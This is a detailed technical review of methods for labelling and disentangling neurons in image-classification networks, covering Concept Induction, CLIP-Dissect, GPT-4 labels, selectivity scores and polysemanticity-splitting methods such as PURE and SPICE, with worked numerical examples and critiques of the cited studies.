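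Neuron 50 also responds to two kinds of room, with a mean activation of 4.56 for bedrooms and 3.00 for living rooms. In this case, a shared object is a plausible explanation. Although "night table" failed, ECII's second choice was again "pillow", with a hit rate of 99% and a mean activation of about 4.4. Beds have pillows and sofas have cushions, so a neuron that detected pillows and cushions would respond to both rooms. It could also be detecting upholstery in general. Pictures of bedrooms without pillows, and of pillows outside any room, would help show which it detects.

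The failed bedroom label shows that neuron 48 isn't simply active all the time, since only 9% of bedroom pictures activate it, compared with 60% of the other pictures. The hit rates for "road" and "Urban Street Scene" are almost equal, but the mean activation is higher for roads (6.15) than for urban streets (4.90). If many of the road pictures show open country, the neuron doesn't need buildings to activate. The network has to recognise both highways and streets, and a road detector would help with both. The 74% non-target rate for "road" isn't strong evidence against that label, because many of the non-target images must show roads.

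An object label and a scene label scored almost the same on neuron 1, which is not in the table. "Crosswalk" had a hit rate of 89% and a non-target rate of 29%, while "Street Scene" had 92% and 30%. The crosswalk images that did not activate the neuron were mostly computer-generated, and one showed a sign and the sky but not the ground. Several of the non-target images that activated it came from searches for other things found on roads.

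### Counting the confirmed labels

The researchers ran a Mann-Whitney U test on the remaining images. This test ranks images by how strongly they activate the neuron and checks whether the target images rank higher than chance would explain. A label can pass even if the neuron responds to most other images, as long as it tends to respond more strongly to the target images. "Lid AND soap dispenser" passed easily for neuron 29, although 80% of the non-target images also activated it.

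| | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Different confirmed labels | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons whose label also passed the significance test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Different labels that passed, as reported | 19 | 5 | 12 |
| Different labels that passed, recounted from the tables | 18 | 5 | 14 |

The recount differs for two reasons. Concept Induction gave "skyscraper" to two neurons, and its label "building" failed the test, which leaves 18 different labels. GPT-4's labels for neurons 14 and 31, "Living Room" and "Urban Street Scene", failed for those neurons but passed for others, so all 14 of its different labels remain. The failure for neuron 31 is probably a misprint. The table gives a *p*-value of 0.164, but the reported test statistic of −2.4 corresponds to about 0.016, which would pass.

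Dalal and colleagues conclude in the 2024 paper that Concept Induction did best, partly because it produced a greater number of distinct labels. They also report that 14 of its labels had hit rates of at least 90%, compared with ten for GPT-4 and four for CLIP-Dissect. But the 14 is a count of neurons, while the ten and four are counts of distinct labels. When neurons are counted for all three methods, GPT-4 has the most with 19, followed by Concept Induction with 14 and CLIP-Dissect with five.

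Neither way of counting is obviously right. Several neurons in a ten-scene classifier may well respond to bathrooms, and the same label would then be correct for all of them. But a scene name can also hide real differences between neurons. GPT-4 labelled neurons 8, 29 and 36 "Bathroom", whereas Concept Induction associated them with showers, soap dispensers and taps. If those differences are real, Concept Induction's labels are more informative.

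The test may also have favoured scene names. The network was trained on photographs of whole places, and a search for "living room" returns similar photographs. But a search for "night table" is likely to return product pictures on a white background, which could fail to activate a neuron that responds to night tables in bedrooms.

The developers of Concept Induction ran this comparison on only one network, and they also chose the word list for CLIP-Dissect and the prompt for GPT-4. CLIP-Dissect lets its user choose the vocabulary, the set of pictures and the measure of similarity, so its eight confirmed neurons are the result of one particular set-up. Dalal and colleagues also mention that CLIP-Dissect may return "zebra" when the right answer is "stripe", the same kind of mistake as returning "bathroom" for a sink. A more neutral comparison would use neurons whose correct labels are known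 in advance, such as a classifier's final outputs, each of which stands for one category.

### Objects that the whole layer can distinguish

The 2024 study also tested whether the layer as a whole contained information about each concept. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each concept to recognise pictures of it from the activations of all 64 neurons. Average accuracy was about 92% for the concepts from Concept Induction, 92% to 93% for those from CLIP-Dissect, and 88% to 89% for those from GPT-4. Vague phrases lowered GPT-4's average. Accuracy was only about 67% for "Indoor Home Setting", compared with at least 95% for "Bedroom".

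The researchers argue that having more concepts, 69 compared with 22 for CLIP-Dissect, lowers Concept Induction's average. When they considered only its 22 best, the average rose to 96%. But this compares the best third of one method's concepts with all of the other's, so it doesn't show that Concept Induction's concepts are better.

The separate classifiers can recognise a concept accurately even if no single neuron detects it. Only 6% of fire hydrant pictures activated neuron 20, which Concept Induction had labelled "fire hydrant", yet the classifiers recognised fire hydrant pictures with at least 92% accuracy. The information may be spread over several neurons. The classifiers could also be recognising the pavements and roads around the hydrants, so high accuracy doesn't show that the layer represents hydrants separately from their surroundings.

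### How the vocabulary and prompt shape the label

Of the 27 neurons with confirmed GPT-4 labels, 25 are labelled with places or settings, and the other two are "Bicycle" and "Toilet Brush". All 20 confirmed labels from Concept Induction name objects or parts of a landscape. Both methods used lists of annotated objects and the same positive examples, so the difference must come mostly from the answers each method allowed. Concept Induction had to choose from the objects in the images and the classes above them, while GPT-4's prompt allowed it to name a "general scenario".

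A scene label from GPT-4 is no evidence that a neuron responds to a scene rather than to objects. If a neuron detected only toilets, its positive examples would also contain taps, mirrors and towels, and GPT-4 could sensibly summarise the list as "Bathroom". Even if a neuron did respond to bathrooms as a whole, Concept Induction could describe it only by the objects found there. Its AND labels can still come close to naming a scene. It labelled neuron 41 "open fireplace AND coffee table", and GPT-4 labelled the same neuron a living room, which is what most people would call a room with both objects.

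CLIP-Dissect compared whole pictures with words, so its labels could name either settings or objects. Seven of its eight confirmed neurons have labels for settings, such as "bathroom" and "highways", and the eighth is labelled "dresser". Its list of single words presumably had no entry for "living room" or "night table", which may be why some neurons got labels such as "furnished" and "room". It labelled seven neurons "restaurants", none of them confirmed, and another "mississauga", the name of a Canadian city.

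People may simply find GPT-4's style of description more natural. *Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) compared how people, GPT-4 and ECII described the difference between two sets of pictures, such as dining rooms and kitchens. GPT-4's descriptions won more comparisons than ECII's for 15 of the first 20 pairs of scenes. But these comparisons were about how well descriptions suit sets of pictures, and a description can suit a neuron's top pictures without identifying what activates the neuron.

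Dalal and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that lines, round shapes, contrast or colour, rather than objects or scenes, might activate some neurons, and suggested adding such features to the vocabulary. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) similarly gives the method computed descriptors of each image. It also leaves images with zero activation out of the negative examples, so the label has to distinguish images that activate the neuron strongly from those that activate it weakly.

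Withholding scene names doesn't reliably keep them out of the labels. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* with a different network, InceptionV3, and the ten largest scene categories of the SUN2012 dataset, again giving ECII only the annotated objects. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the significance test. The confirmed labels included "bedroom AND duvet" and "city". Perhaps an annotator had outlined a bedroom visible through a doorway or a city in the distance.

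Six more neurons got the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognise. The same is true of "skyscraper" in both studies. Each label can mean an object or a kind of place, and a search for either will usually return photographs that fit both senses.

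## How often labelled neurons respond to the wrong images

A label can fit nearly all of a neuron's top images and still be a poor guide to when the neuron activates. In 2020, Ella Gale and four colleagues checked how often neurons with object labels also respond to other things. Their paper, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, concludes that image classifiers don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion depends partly on what counts as a detector, but the paper also shows that a neuron can score very well on one measure and badly on another.

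### Measures of selectivity

Gale and colleagues worked mainly with AlexNet trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They recorded the activations of 5,210 neurons in its last three hidden layers for the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly. They then compared several measures of how selective each neuron is for a category:

- **Precision among top images** is the share of the 60 most strongly activating images that belong to one category. It approximates the measure used in the Places-CNN study.
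- **Class-conditional mean activity selectivity**, or CCMAS, compares a neuron's mean activation inside a category, *a*, with its mean outside it, *b*. It equals (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*).
- **Localist selectivity** requires every image in the category to activate the neuron more strongly than any image outside it.
- **Hit rate at perfect precision** is the share of the category's images that activate the neuron more strongly than any image outside the category.
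- **Maximum informedness** is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, for the category and threshold that make the difference largest.

CCMAS can be misleading. A neuron that activates on a single photograph of a bathroom and nothing else has a CCMAS of 1. A neuron that always outputs 0.9 for bathrooms and 0.8 for everything else separates the two perfectly, but its CCMAS is only 0.1/1.7, or 0.06. One neuron in AlexNet had a CCMAS of 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw".

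None of the neurons met the localist standard. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One of these 14 had a precision of 0.97 for monarch butterflies. Only 8% of the butterfly images activated it more strongly than all the non-butterfly images did, and no neuron in the study had a higher share.

How selective another butterfly neuron appears depends on the activation threshold. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed butterflies, which gives a precision of 0.98. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 butterfly images, and another 72 did not activate it at all. Its informedness peaked at 0.82, at a much lower threshold that most butterfly images passed, but about 99% of the images above that threshold showed something else.

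The paper calls this 99% a false-alarm rate, but it is a share of the activating images. The false-alarm rate in the usual sense, the share of non-butterflies that activate the neuron, can be at most 18% if informedness is 0.82. The two figures are compatible because butterflies make up only 0.17% of the images. (For the neuron with the highest informedness, 0.91, the paper also reports over 99%, although its other figures imply at most about 98%.)

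Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers images that a program had generated to activate particular neurons, and asked whether each neuron's images had an object or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output neurons, but for only 4% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the dense layer after it.

### Bus neurons in networks trained on places

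The researchers then tested neurons that Network Dissection had labelled "bus", including some in networks trained on Places365. They used 100 images from each ImageNet category, so 300 of the 100,000 images came from the categories for school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. The table shows four of the seven bus neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

| Neuron | IoU for "bus" | Buses that activate it | Other images that activate it | Buses among its top 100 images |
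|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 53 |
| 191 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 63.9% | 45 |
| 333 | 0.08 | 99.0% | 71.4% | 24 |
| 131 | 0.04 | 93.7% | 22.3% | 8 |

The two middle percentages use a very low threshold, counting any activation above zero. Neuron 20 has a mean activation of 157.6 for buses and 15.2 for other images, so a higher threshold would exclude many of the false alarms. If only its top 100 images count, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.05% (47/99,700), but the hit rate also falls, to 18% (53/300). The neuron is therefore a poor bus detector at either threshold. Its activation still gives a lot of information about whether an image shows a bus, since 100 images chosen at random would include even one bus only about one time in four.

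The results for GoogLeNet, another classifier, were worse. In the version trained on Places365, the neuron with the highest IoU for "bus" activated on every image of a bus and on 91% of the other images. In the version trained on ImageNet, the 100 images that most activated the neuron with the highest IoU for "bus" included no buses.

These counts treat any image outside the three bus categories as a non-bus. An image in the category "traffic light" would count against a bus neuron even if it showed a bus. Suppose a neuron activates exactly when a bus is visible, which happens in 300 images in the bus categories and 200 in other categories. Its measured precision would be 300/500, or 60%, although it makes no mistakes. Unlabelled buses can't explain the roughly 49,000 other images that activate neuron 20, but they may explain some of the 47 in its top 100.

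Using only ImageNet's categories also makes neurons look less selective than they are when they respond to features that several categories share. A neuron that responded to every wheel and nothing else would look like a poor detector of buses, cars and bicycles, just as a perfect sink neuron looks like a poor bathroom detector. Gale and colleagues themselves suggest that their butterfly neuron responds to an unknown feature more common in monarch butterflies than in other categories.

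### Can weak detectors work together?

One defence of labels such as "bus" is that a neuron can be useful even if it also responds to other things, because later layers combine many neurons. Ablation studies support this by showing that removing a few neurons can greatly reduce accuracy on particular categories. Gale and colleagues accept that finding but don't think it justifies the word "detector". They consider the choice of standard a matter of terminology, and suggest that one reasonable standard would require a neuron to respond to most images of the object, and to more images with the object than without it.

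In an invented example, 300 of 100,000 images show buses, and three neurons each activate on 90% of the bus images and 10% of the others. When a given neuron activates, the chance that the image shows a bus is 270/(270 + 9,970), or 2.6%. If the neurons' errors are independent, all three activate on 72.9% of the bus images and 0.1% of the others. When all three activate, the chance of a bus is therefore about 219/(219 + 100), or 69%. However, neurons that respond to similar features tend to respond to the same wrong images, so combining real neurons may raise the chance by less.

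### Why a high hit rate is not enough

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test images show bathrooms, and that a neuron labelled "bathroom" activates on 95% of those and 50% of the others. It activates on 95 bathroom images and 450 other images, so only 17% (95/545) of the images that activate it show bathrooms. Seeing the neuron activate should raise our estimate that an image shows a bathroom only from 10% to 17%.

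In general, if *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of images that show what the label names,

precision = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The table gives the precision for a hit rate of 95%.

| Share of images showing bathrooms | False-alarm rate 50% | False-alarm rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 17% | 68% |
| 50% | 66% | 95% |

GPT-4 gave the label "Bathroom" to neuron 8 of a network trained to classify ten kinds of scene. The neuron responded to 99% of bathroom images, but also to 48% of other images.

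### Higher thresholds and groups of neurons

In May 2024, the Kansas State group studied that classifier again in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. For Concept Induction labels with hit rates above 80%, they measured how often non-target images from Google activated the neurons. They used four cut-offs: activation above zero, and above 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's recorded maximum.

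The researchers also tested groups of neurons with related labels. They counted a group as active only when every neuron in it was active. The 64 neurons can form 2⁶⁴ groups, far too many to test. The table gives percentages of images.

| Label | Neurons | Target images above 0 | Non-target above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | 48 | 100.0 | 76.8 | 47.9 | 18.8 | 3.8 |
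| road | 48, 51 | 97.1 | 44.6 | 17.7 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| building | 0 | 89.0 | 72.3 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| building | 0, 63 | 80.2 | 43.4 | 12.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| skyscraper | 63 | 94.4 | 51.6 | 20.6 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| skyscraper | 22, 26, 54, 63 | 80.6 | 13.1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.0 |

Requiring the neurons to activate together removes many more false alarms than hits. If 10% of images showed skyscrapers, an activation of neuron 63 alone would mean a 17% chance of a skyscraper, while an activation of all four neurons would mean a 41% chance. But their false alarms tend to overlap. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 activate on 55%, 70% and 52% of the non-target images. If these errors were independent, all three would activate on about 20% of those images, but the reported figure is 29%.

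Raising the cut-off also reduces non-target activation, but the study reports hit rates only for activations above zero. For neuron 1, labelled "crosswalk", only 1.5% of the non-target images passed the 40% cut-off, an activation of 4.36. But the crosswalk images in the earlier tests had a median activation of 4.13, so more than half of them would fail the cut-off too.

The study also mistakes the false-alarm rate for the chance that a detection is wrong. At the 20% cut-off, 12.4% of non-target images activated neuron 62, labelled "buffet". The paper infers that when this neuron passes the cut-off, "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. If 100 of 1,000 images showed buffets and all 100 activated the neuron, about 111 of the other 900 would too, and "buffet" would be wrong in 53% of detections. If only 10 images showed buffets, it would be wrong in 92%.

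### Checking the rates on annotated photographs

The researchers then measured non-target activation on 1,050 randomly chosen ADE20K photographs. They found the existing annotations too incomplete to show which photographs were non-targets, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to add missing labels. Five workers looked at each batch of 30 photographs and ticked all the labels that applied from a list. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for Google images first, then the percentage for ADE20K.

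| Label | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road (neurons 48 and 51) | 44.6 / 8.5 | 17.7 / 7.0 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 0.7 / 0.9 |
| crosswalk (neuron 1) | 28.2 / 21.5 | 6.8 / 16.4 | 1.5 / 9.8 | 0.5 / 2.9 |
| tap AND shower screen (neuron 36) | 72.6 / 62.6 | 32.6 / 13.2 | 7.8 / 4.7 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| shower stall AND cistern (neuron 8) | 53.2 / 26.0 | 24.8 / 9.7 | 8.5 / 5.0 | 1.4 / 1.0 |

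For activations above zero, 28 of the 33 labels had a lower non-target rate on ADE20K than on Google images. The drop for "road" was especially large, probably in part because many of the Google images that counted as non-targets showed roads. The ADE20K photographs also include many rooms, where neither road neuron is likely to activate.

The rate for "crosswalk" rose at the higher cut-offs, for example from 1.5% to 9.8% at the 40% cut-off. ADE20K has many street photographs, and some without a crosswalk seem to activate neuron 1 strongly. On Google images, GPT-4's label "Street Scene" had scored about as well as "crosswalk". The ADE20K results make "Street Scene", or a label for something else common in streets, look more likely.

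The study's significance tests don't reliably identify labels whose rates did not rise on ADE20K. For each label and cut-off, the researchers tested whether non-target activation was lower on ADE20K, and called the label "confirmed" if the result was significant. But "crosswalk" was confirmed at the 40% cut-off even though its rate was over six times higher on ADE20K. At the 60% cut-off, 11 of the 23 confirmed labels had higher rates on ADE20K. The test may have compared something other than these percentages, such as how strongly the images activated the neurons. The rate for "buffet" at the 20% cut-off also rose from 12.4% to 25.8%, so the supposed upper limit did not hold even for false alarms.

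### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A useful score should fall when someone replaces the right label with one that is too broad or too narrow. Suppose a set of 1,000 images includes 400 of rooms, of which 100 show bedrooms and 100 show bathrooms. Taps are visible in 50 of the bathrooms and in no other image. One neuron activates on exactly the bedrooms, and another on exactly the bathrooms. The labels "bedroom" and "bathroom" would get 1.00 on every score in this table.

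| Score | "room" for the bedroom neuron | "tap" for the bathroom neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hit rate | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.50 |

You can't tell from precision that "room" is too broad, or from the hit rate that "tap" is too narrow. Balanced accuracy, which weights targets and non-targets equally, falls only slightly for "tap" and would stay above 0.999 with the same 100 bathrooms among 100,000 images.

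Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scores have these two weaknesses, using vision and language models. One test doubles a label's coverage by adding random images, and the other removes the label from about half of the images that had it. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in real networks and in simulations. For some of the scores, the table gives the percentage of real neurons for which the score fell.

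| Score | Label made too broad | Label made too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| Correlation, top and random images only | 60.3 | 87.8 |
| Hit rate | 99.8 | 45.7 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.5 | 64.2 |
| Chance that a target image outranks a non-target image | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Difference in mean activation | 99.3 | 59.8 |
| Accuracy | 70.4 | 23.8 |
| IoU | 99.8 | 93.6 |
| Correlation | 99.9 | 99.4 |

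Of the scores in the table, only IoU and correlation passed. Correlation measures how closely a neuron's activation tracks the presence of what the label names. Three scores outside the table also passed: the F1-score, which combines precision and hit rate; cosine similarity; and the area under a precision-recall curve. Most scores behaved similarly when the researchers used real broader and narrower ImageNet categories instead of random changes.

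Several measures from the earlier studies are weak at exposing labels that are too narrow, so they can hide polysemanticity. For example, if a neuron responds to both bathrooms and fire escapes, "bathroom" is too narrow a label, but it can still have a perfect hit rate because the neuron responds to every bathroom image. Balanced accuracy has this weakness, and so does informedness, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The Mann-Whitney test, which the Kansas State group used on its labels, has it too, because the test is based on how often target images outrank non-target images.

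These failures happen mainly because most concepts are rare. If a test set contains 365 scenes in equal numbers, removing half the labels for one scene lowers the balanced accuracy of a perfect scene neuron by only about 0.0007. Oversampling the top images causes the opposite problem. In one test, half of the 50 images came from the neuron's strongest activations and the rest were random. Few of the random images had the extra labels, so correlation often did not fall for broad labels.

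Even IoU did poorly in one test on scenes. When the researchers made the labels too narrow for the output neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, IoU fell for only 57% of neurons, while correlation fell for 99%. A strict activation threshold may explain this. If a neuron activates on 10 of 100 bathrooms and no other images, its IoU for "bathroom" is 0.10. Removing half the labels at random leaves about 50 labelled bathrooms. If the neuron activates on five of them, as expected on average, its IoU falls to 5/55, or 0.09. If it activates on six, its IoU rises to 6/54, or 0.11. IoU did much better on the last hidden layer, where it fell for 99.8% of neurons, but the researchers had chosen those neurons' labels by their IoU.

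### Choosing a score in practice

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score matched neurons to labels already known to be correct, such as a classifier's output categories. They scored every pairing of neuron and label and measured how well the correct pairings ranked above the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and precision 0.67. Most of the neurons tested were output neurons, and hidden neurons may behave differently.

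Cosine similarity averaged 0.87, but its result fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when the researchers added 1 to every activation in a bird classifier. This happened because cosine similarity then gave higher scores to labels that applied to nearly every image. Correlation did not change, so the researchers recommend it instead.

Many human studies measure only precision because it is cheap: people need to check only the images that activate the neuron. Finding images for a label with a search engine or an image generator makes the hit rate easy to measure too. But, as in the Kansas State tests, some of the supposed non-targets may also show what the label names. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring the hit rate on generated images, asking people to judge precision on real ones, and combining the two in the F1-score:

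F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate).

For the invented bathroom neuron with a hit rate of 95% and a precision of 17%, the F1-score is only 0.29.

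## Separating the meanings of one neuron

If a neuron responds to both bathrooms and fire escapes, no single word describes it well. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to split such neurons into parts with one meaning each. Most of their methods take the images that activate a neuron most strongly, sort them into groups and treat each group as a separate meaning. The groups depend on what the method compares. A method that compares whole photographs can put bathrooms and kitchens in different groups even if the neuron responds only to sinks.

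### Clustering the top images

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, split neurons in a late layer of InceptionV3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The layer has 2,048 neurons. For each neuron they study, their method takes five steps:

1. It finds the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. It describes each of these images by 2,048 numbers, which are the average activations of all the layer's neurons over the whole image.
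3. It repeatedly merges the images or groups whose numbers are closest, and stops when the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold. This fixes the number of groups.
4. It sorts the images again with k-means, using that number, then removes outliers and any group with fewer than five images.
5. It averages the numbers in each group. The result is a direction in the layer's activations, called a concept vector.

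Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports images, and three of its top images show net-like patterns. The method found three groups and dropped the net group because it was too small. The images furthest along one of the two remaining directions show apples, and those furthest along the other show sports. Images generated to match the apple direction contain round shapes with a hollow like the one around an apple's stem, and those generated for the sports direction contain large green squares like playing fields.

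The number of meanings found for a neuron depends on the threshold. The supplement to *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (2023) shows that neuron 35 has three groups at 15, the threshold used in the paper, but two at any threshold from about 16 to 28. Neuron 1, which responds to underwater images, splits into general underwater scenes and scuba divers, but a higher threshold merges the two. The neuron may simply respond to the water in both. O'Mahony and colleagues say that its two features are not entirely different concepts.

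Eight people were also asked to find the odd one out among images from different groups, and all eight always succeeded. This shows that the groups look coherent, but people would also easily pick a kitchen out of a set of bathrooms. A concept vector is not specific to the neuron it came from because it averages the whole layer's activations, so a picture of an apple could lie far along the apple direction even if it hardly activated neuron 35.

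### How a sink neuron gets two meanings

In an invented example, a layer has three neurons, which detect sinks, bathtubs and stoves. The top images for the sink neuron are bathrooms and kitchens with these average activations:

| Neuron | Bathroom photographs | Kitchen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| sink | 5 | 5 |
| bathtub | 4 | 0 |
| stove | 0 | 4 |

The distance between a bathroom and a kitchen is √(0² + 4² + 4²), or about 5.7, and the distance between two bathrooms is zero. The photographs therefore form two tight groups. A researcher could report from these groups that the sink neuron has a bathroom meaning and a kitchen meaning, even though the distance between the groups comes entirely from the other two neurons.

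One way to avoid this is to crop each photograph to the area that activated the neuron. Another is to compare the causes of the activation in the layer below. Suppose that in both bathrooms and kitchens, a basin detector contributes 3 to the sink neuron's activation and a tap detector contributes 2. The two rooms are then identical by this measure, so there is no reason to split them. This prediction follows from how the methods work and still needs to be tested on a neuron known to respond only to sinks.

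### Grouping images by what drives the neuron

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, group a neuron's top 100 images by cause. For each image, they calculate how much every neuron in the layer below contributed to the activation. The contribution of lower neuron *i* to neuron *k* is

*R*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ × ∂*A*ₖ/∂*A*ᵢ,

which is the lower neuron's activation multiplied by the sensitivity of neuron *k* to it. For example, a lower neuron with an activation of 2 and a sensitivity of 1.5 contributes 3. K-means then sorts the images by their lists of contributions. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron", and a new image goes to the group with the most similar contributions. The network itself doesn't change. In one of their examples, a neuron splits into hairy dogs and mazes.

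To compare PURE with grouping by whole-layer activations, the researchers cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Crops in a good group resemble each other and differ from those in other groups. PURE's groups were better separated than the activation-based ones in three sizes of ResNet, whether there were two, three, four or five groups. In ResNet-101, the result was close to that of grouping the crops directly with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. The researchers call the improvement significant but show its size only in charts.

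A neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon shows where the advantage comes from. Some of its top images also contain airplanes or boats. These objects change the activations of other neurons in the layer, so activation-based grouping overestimates how different the images are. This is the same mistake as in the sink example, but in a real neuron with a scene-like label. PURE is less affected because the contributions it uses cover only what drives this neuron.

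However, CLIP can separate images that activate a neuron for the same reason. Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which appear in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in different groups, so a method that correctly kept them together would get a worse score. Cropping therefore doesn't fully solve the sink problem. If CLIP represents a white washbasin and a steel kitchen sink very differently, it could separate them even when the rest of each room is cropped out.

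PURE also needs the number of groups in advance, and k-means set to two groups will split even a neuron with one meaning. The researchers therefore check how much a split improves the similarity of the crops. Only a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons showed a large improvement, so the researchers conclude that most of the neurons have roughly one meaning. O'Mahony and colleagues had found some polysemanticity in most of the InceptionV3 neurons they analysed. The two studies used different networks and methods, and O'Mahony and colleagues' activation-based method is more likely to count differences in the background as meanings.

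### Do two classes have the same cause?

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) address the shared-object problem in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They treat a neuron that matters for two classes as only a candidate for polysemanticity, because it might detect something both classes share, as two breeds of dog do. For each class, they average the contributions from the layer below, then compare the two averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the patterns match and 0 when they have nothing in common. They call the neuron polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5.

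Neuron 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with a similarity of 0.47. One method splits such a neuron by making two copies and removing from each the inputs that matter mainly to the other class. It then subtracts a third copy to correct for the inputs that the first two share, so the network's output stays the same. On average over all the neurons split this way, each copy kept roughly the original activation on images of its own class (114% and 125%) and fell slightly below zero on images of the other (−9% and −21%).

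In a scene classifier, the same comparison could show whether bathrooms and kitchens activate a neuron through the same inputs. For a neuron that detects sinks, the similarity should be high unless sinks look different in the two rooms. Suppose that the neuron's inputs detect basin shapes, white ceramic and steel. They contribute 2, 3 and 0 to its activation in bathrooms, and 2, 0 and 3 in kitchens. The cosine similarity is 4/13, or 0.31, so the method would classify the neuron as polysemantic even though it detects only sinks.

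The opposite mistake, treating two meanings as one, is also possible. If an input is polysemantic and responds to both bathtubs and stoves, a neuron that relies on it will have the same immediate cause in bathrooms and kitchens. The two meanings would be separate only in an earlier layer.

### The Polysemanticity Index

PURE assumes that a researcher already has a neuron to split. In August 2025, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, proposed a score for finding suitable neurons. They tested it on a ResNet-50, using photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 of ImageNet's categories. For each neuron, they take the 50 patches of photographs that activate it most strongly, convert them to lists of numbers with CLIP and sort them into two to five groups. The index combines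 three scores:

- **Separability** measures how distinct the groups are. If *a* is a patch's mean distance to its own group and *b* its mean distance to the nearest other group, the patch scores (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*). The method chooses the number of groups with the highest average.
- **Label alignment** measures how well the groups match the photographs' category labels, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.
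- **Distinctness** compares each group with 1,602 short text prompts and takes the gap between the best match and the second best.

The index is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, one for each score. Each number is based on the difference between the score and its values on 20 randomised versions of the data, with 0.5 being what chance would produce. A neuron with no structure should therefore have an index of about 0.5³, or 0.125. A neuron whose three scores are all two standard deviations above chance has an index of 0.88³, or 0.68. If its distinctness is no better than chance and the other two scores stay the same, the index falls to 0.39.

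Scores were higher in the last block of layers (layer4) than in the one before it (layer3). One high-scoring neuron's responses were split almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage, while a lower-scoring neuron responded consistently to dog faces. The probability that a randomly chosen layer4 neuron scores higher than randomised data is 0.987 in the results table but 0.599 in the text.

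The calibration of separability looks faulty. Gupta and Kumar randomise the data by applying the same rotation to every patch's list of numbers. This leaves every distance unchanged, so the separability score should also stay the same, apart from small variations in how k-means runs. Yet they report that separability alone perfectly distinguishes real neurons from randomised data, so either the description or the result is probably wrong. The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.42, and distinctness scores from two different text encoders correlated at about 0.21.

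On a scene dataset, the index could give a higher score to the mistake in the sink example. If bathroom sinks and kitchen sinks fell into separate groups, the groups would match the scene labels, and label alignment would rise. Distinctness measures only whether each group has a clear name, so two groups both named "sink" could still score highly on it.

The crops may not help much either. Each is as large as the neuron's receptive field, but Gupta and Kumar don't give that size in pixels. In both ResNet-50 blocks, the area that can in theory affect a neuron at the end of the block is wider than the 224-pixel image. If they used that area, each crop contains most or all of the photograph. Measured receptive fields tend to be smaller, as the Places-CNN study found.

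Gupta and Kumar also took photographs for ten high-scoring neurons and replaced the patch that activated each neuron most strongly. A replacement from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 relative to the neuron's usual range. A replacement from the neuron's other group or from an unrelated neuron lowered it. Putting a same-group patch elsewhere in the photograph hardly changed the activation at the original position.

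They take this as evidence that the groups cause the activations, which seems fair for patches in the same group. But the drop for the other group is puzzling, because a neuron with two meanings should respond to both. Perhaps those patches activate it only in suitable surroundings. Swaps between groups also can't show whether a neuron responds to a shared object or has two meanings. A neuron that detects sinks in general should stay active when a kitchen sink replaces a bathroom sink, but so should one that responds separately to each kind.

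### Letting the method choose the number of groups

*SPICE*, which Lee, Kwon and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, determines the number of groups for each neuron automatically. It also avoids rules that work for only one type of network, so it can compare convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches and repeatedly mix information between them through attention. Lee, Kwon and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic comparison of polysemanticity across the two types.

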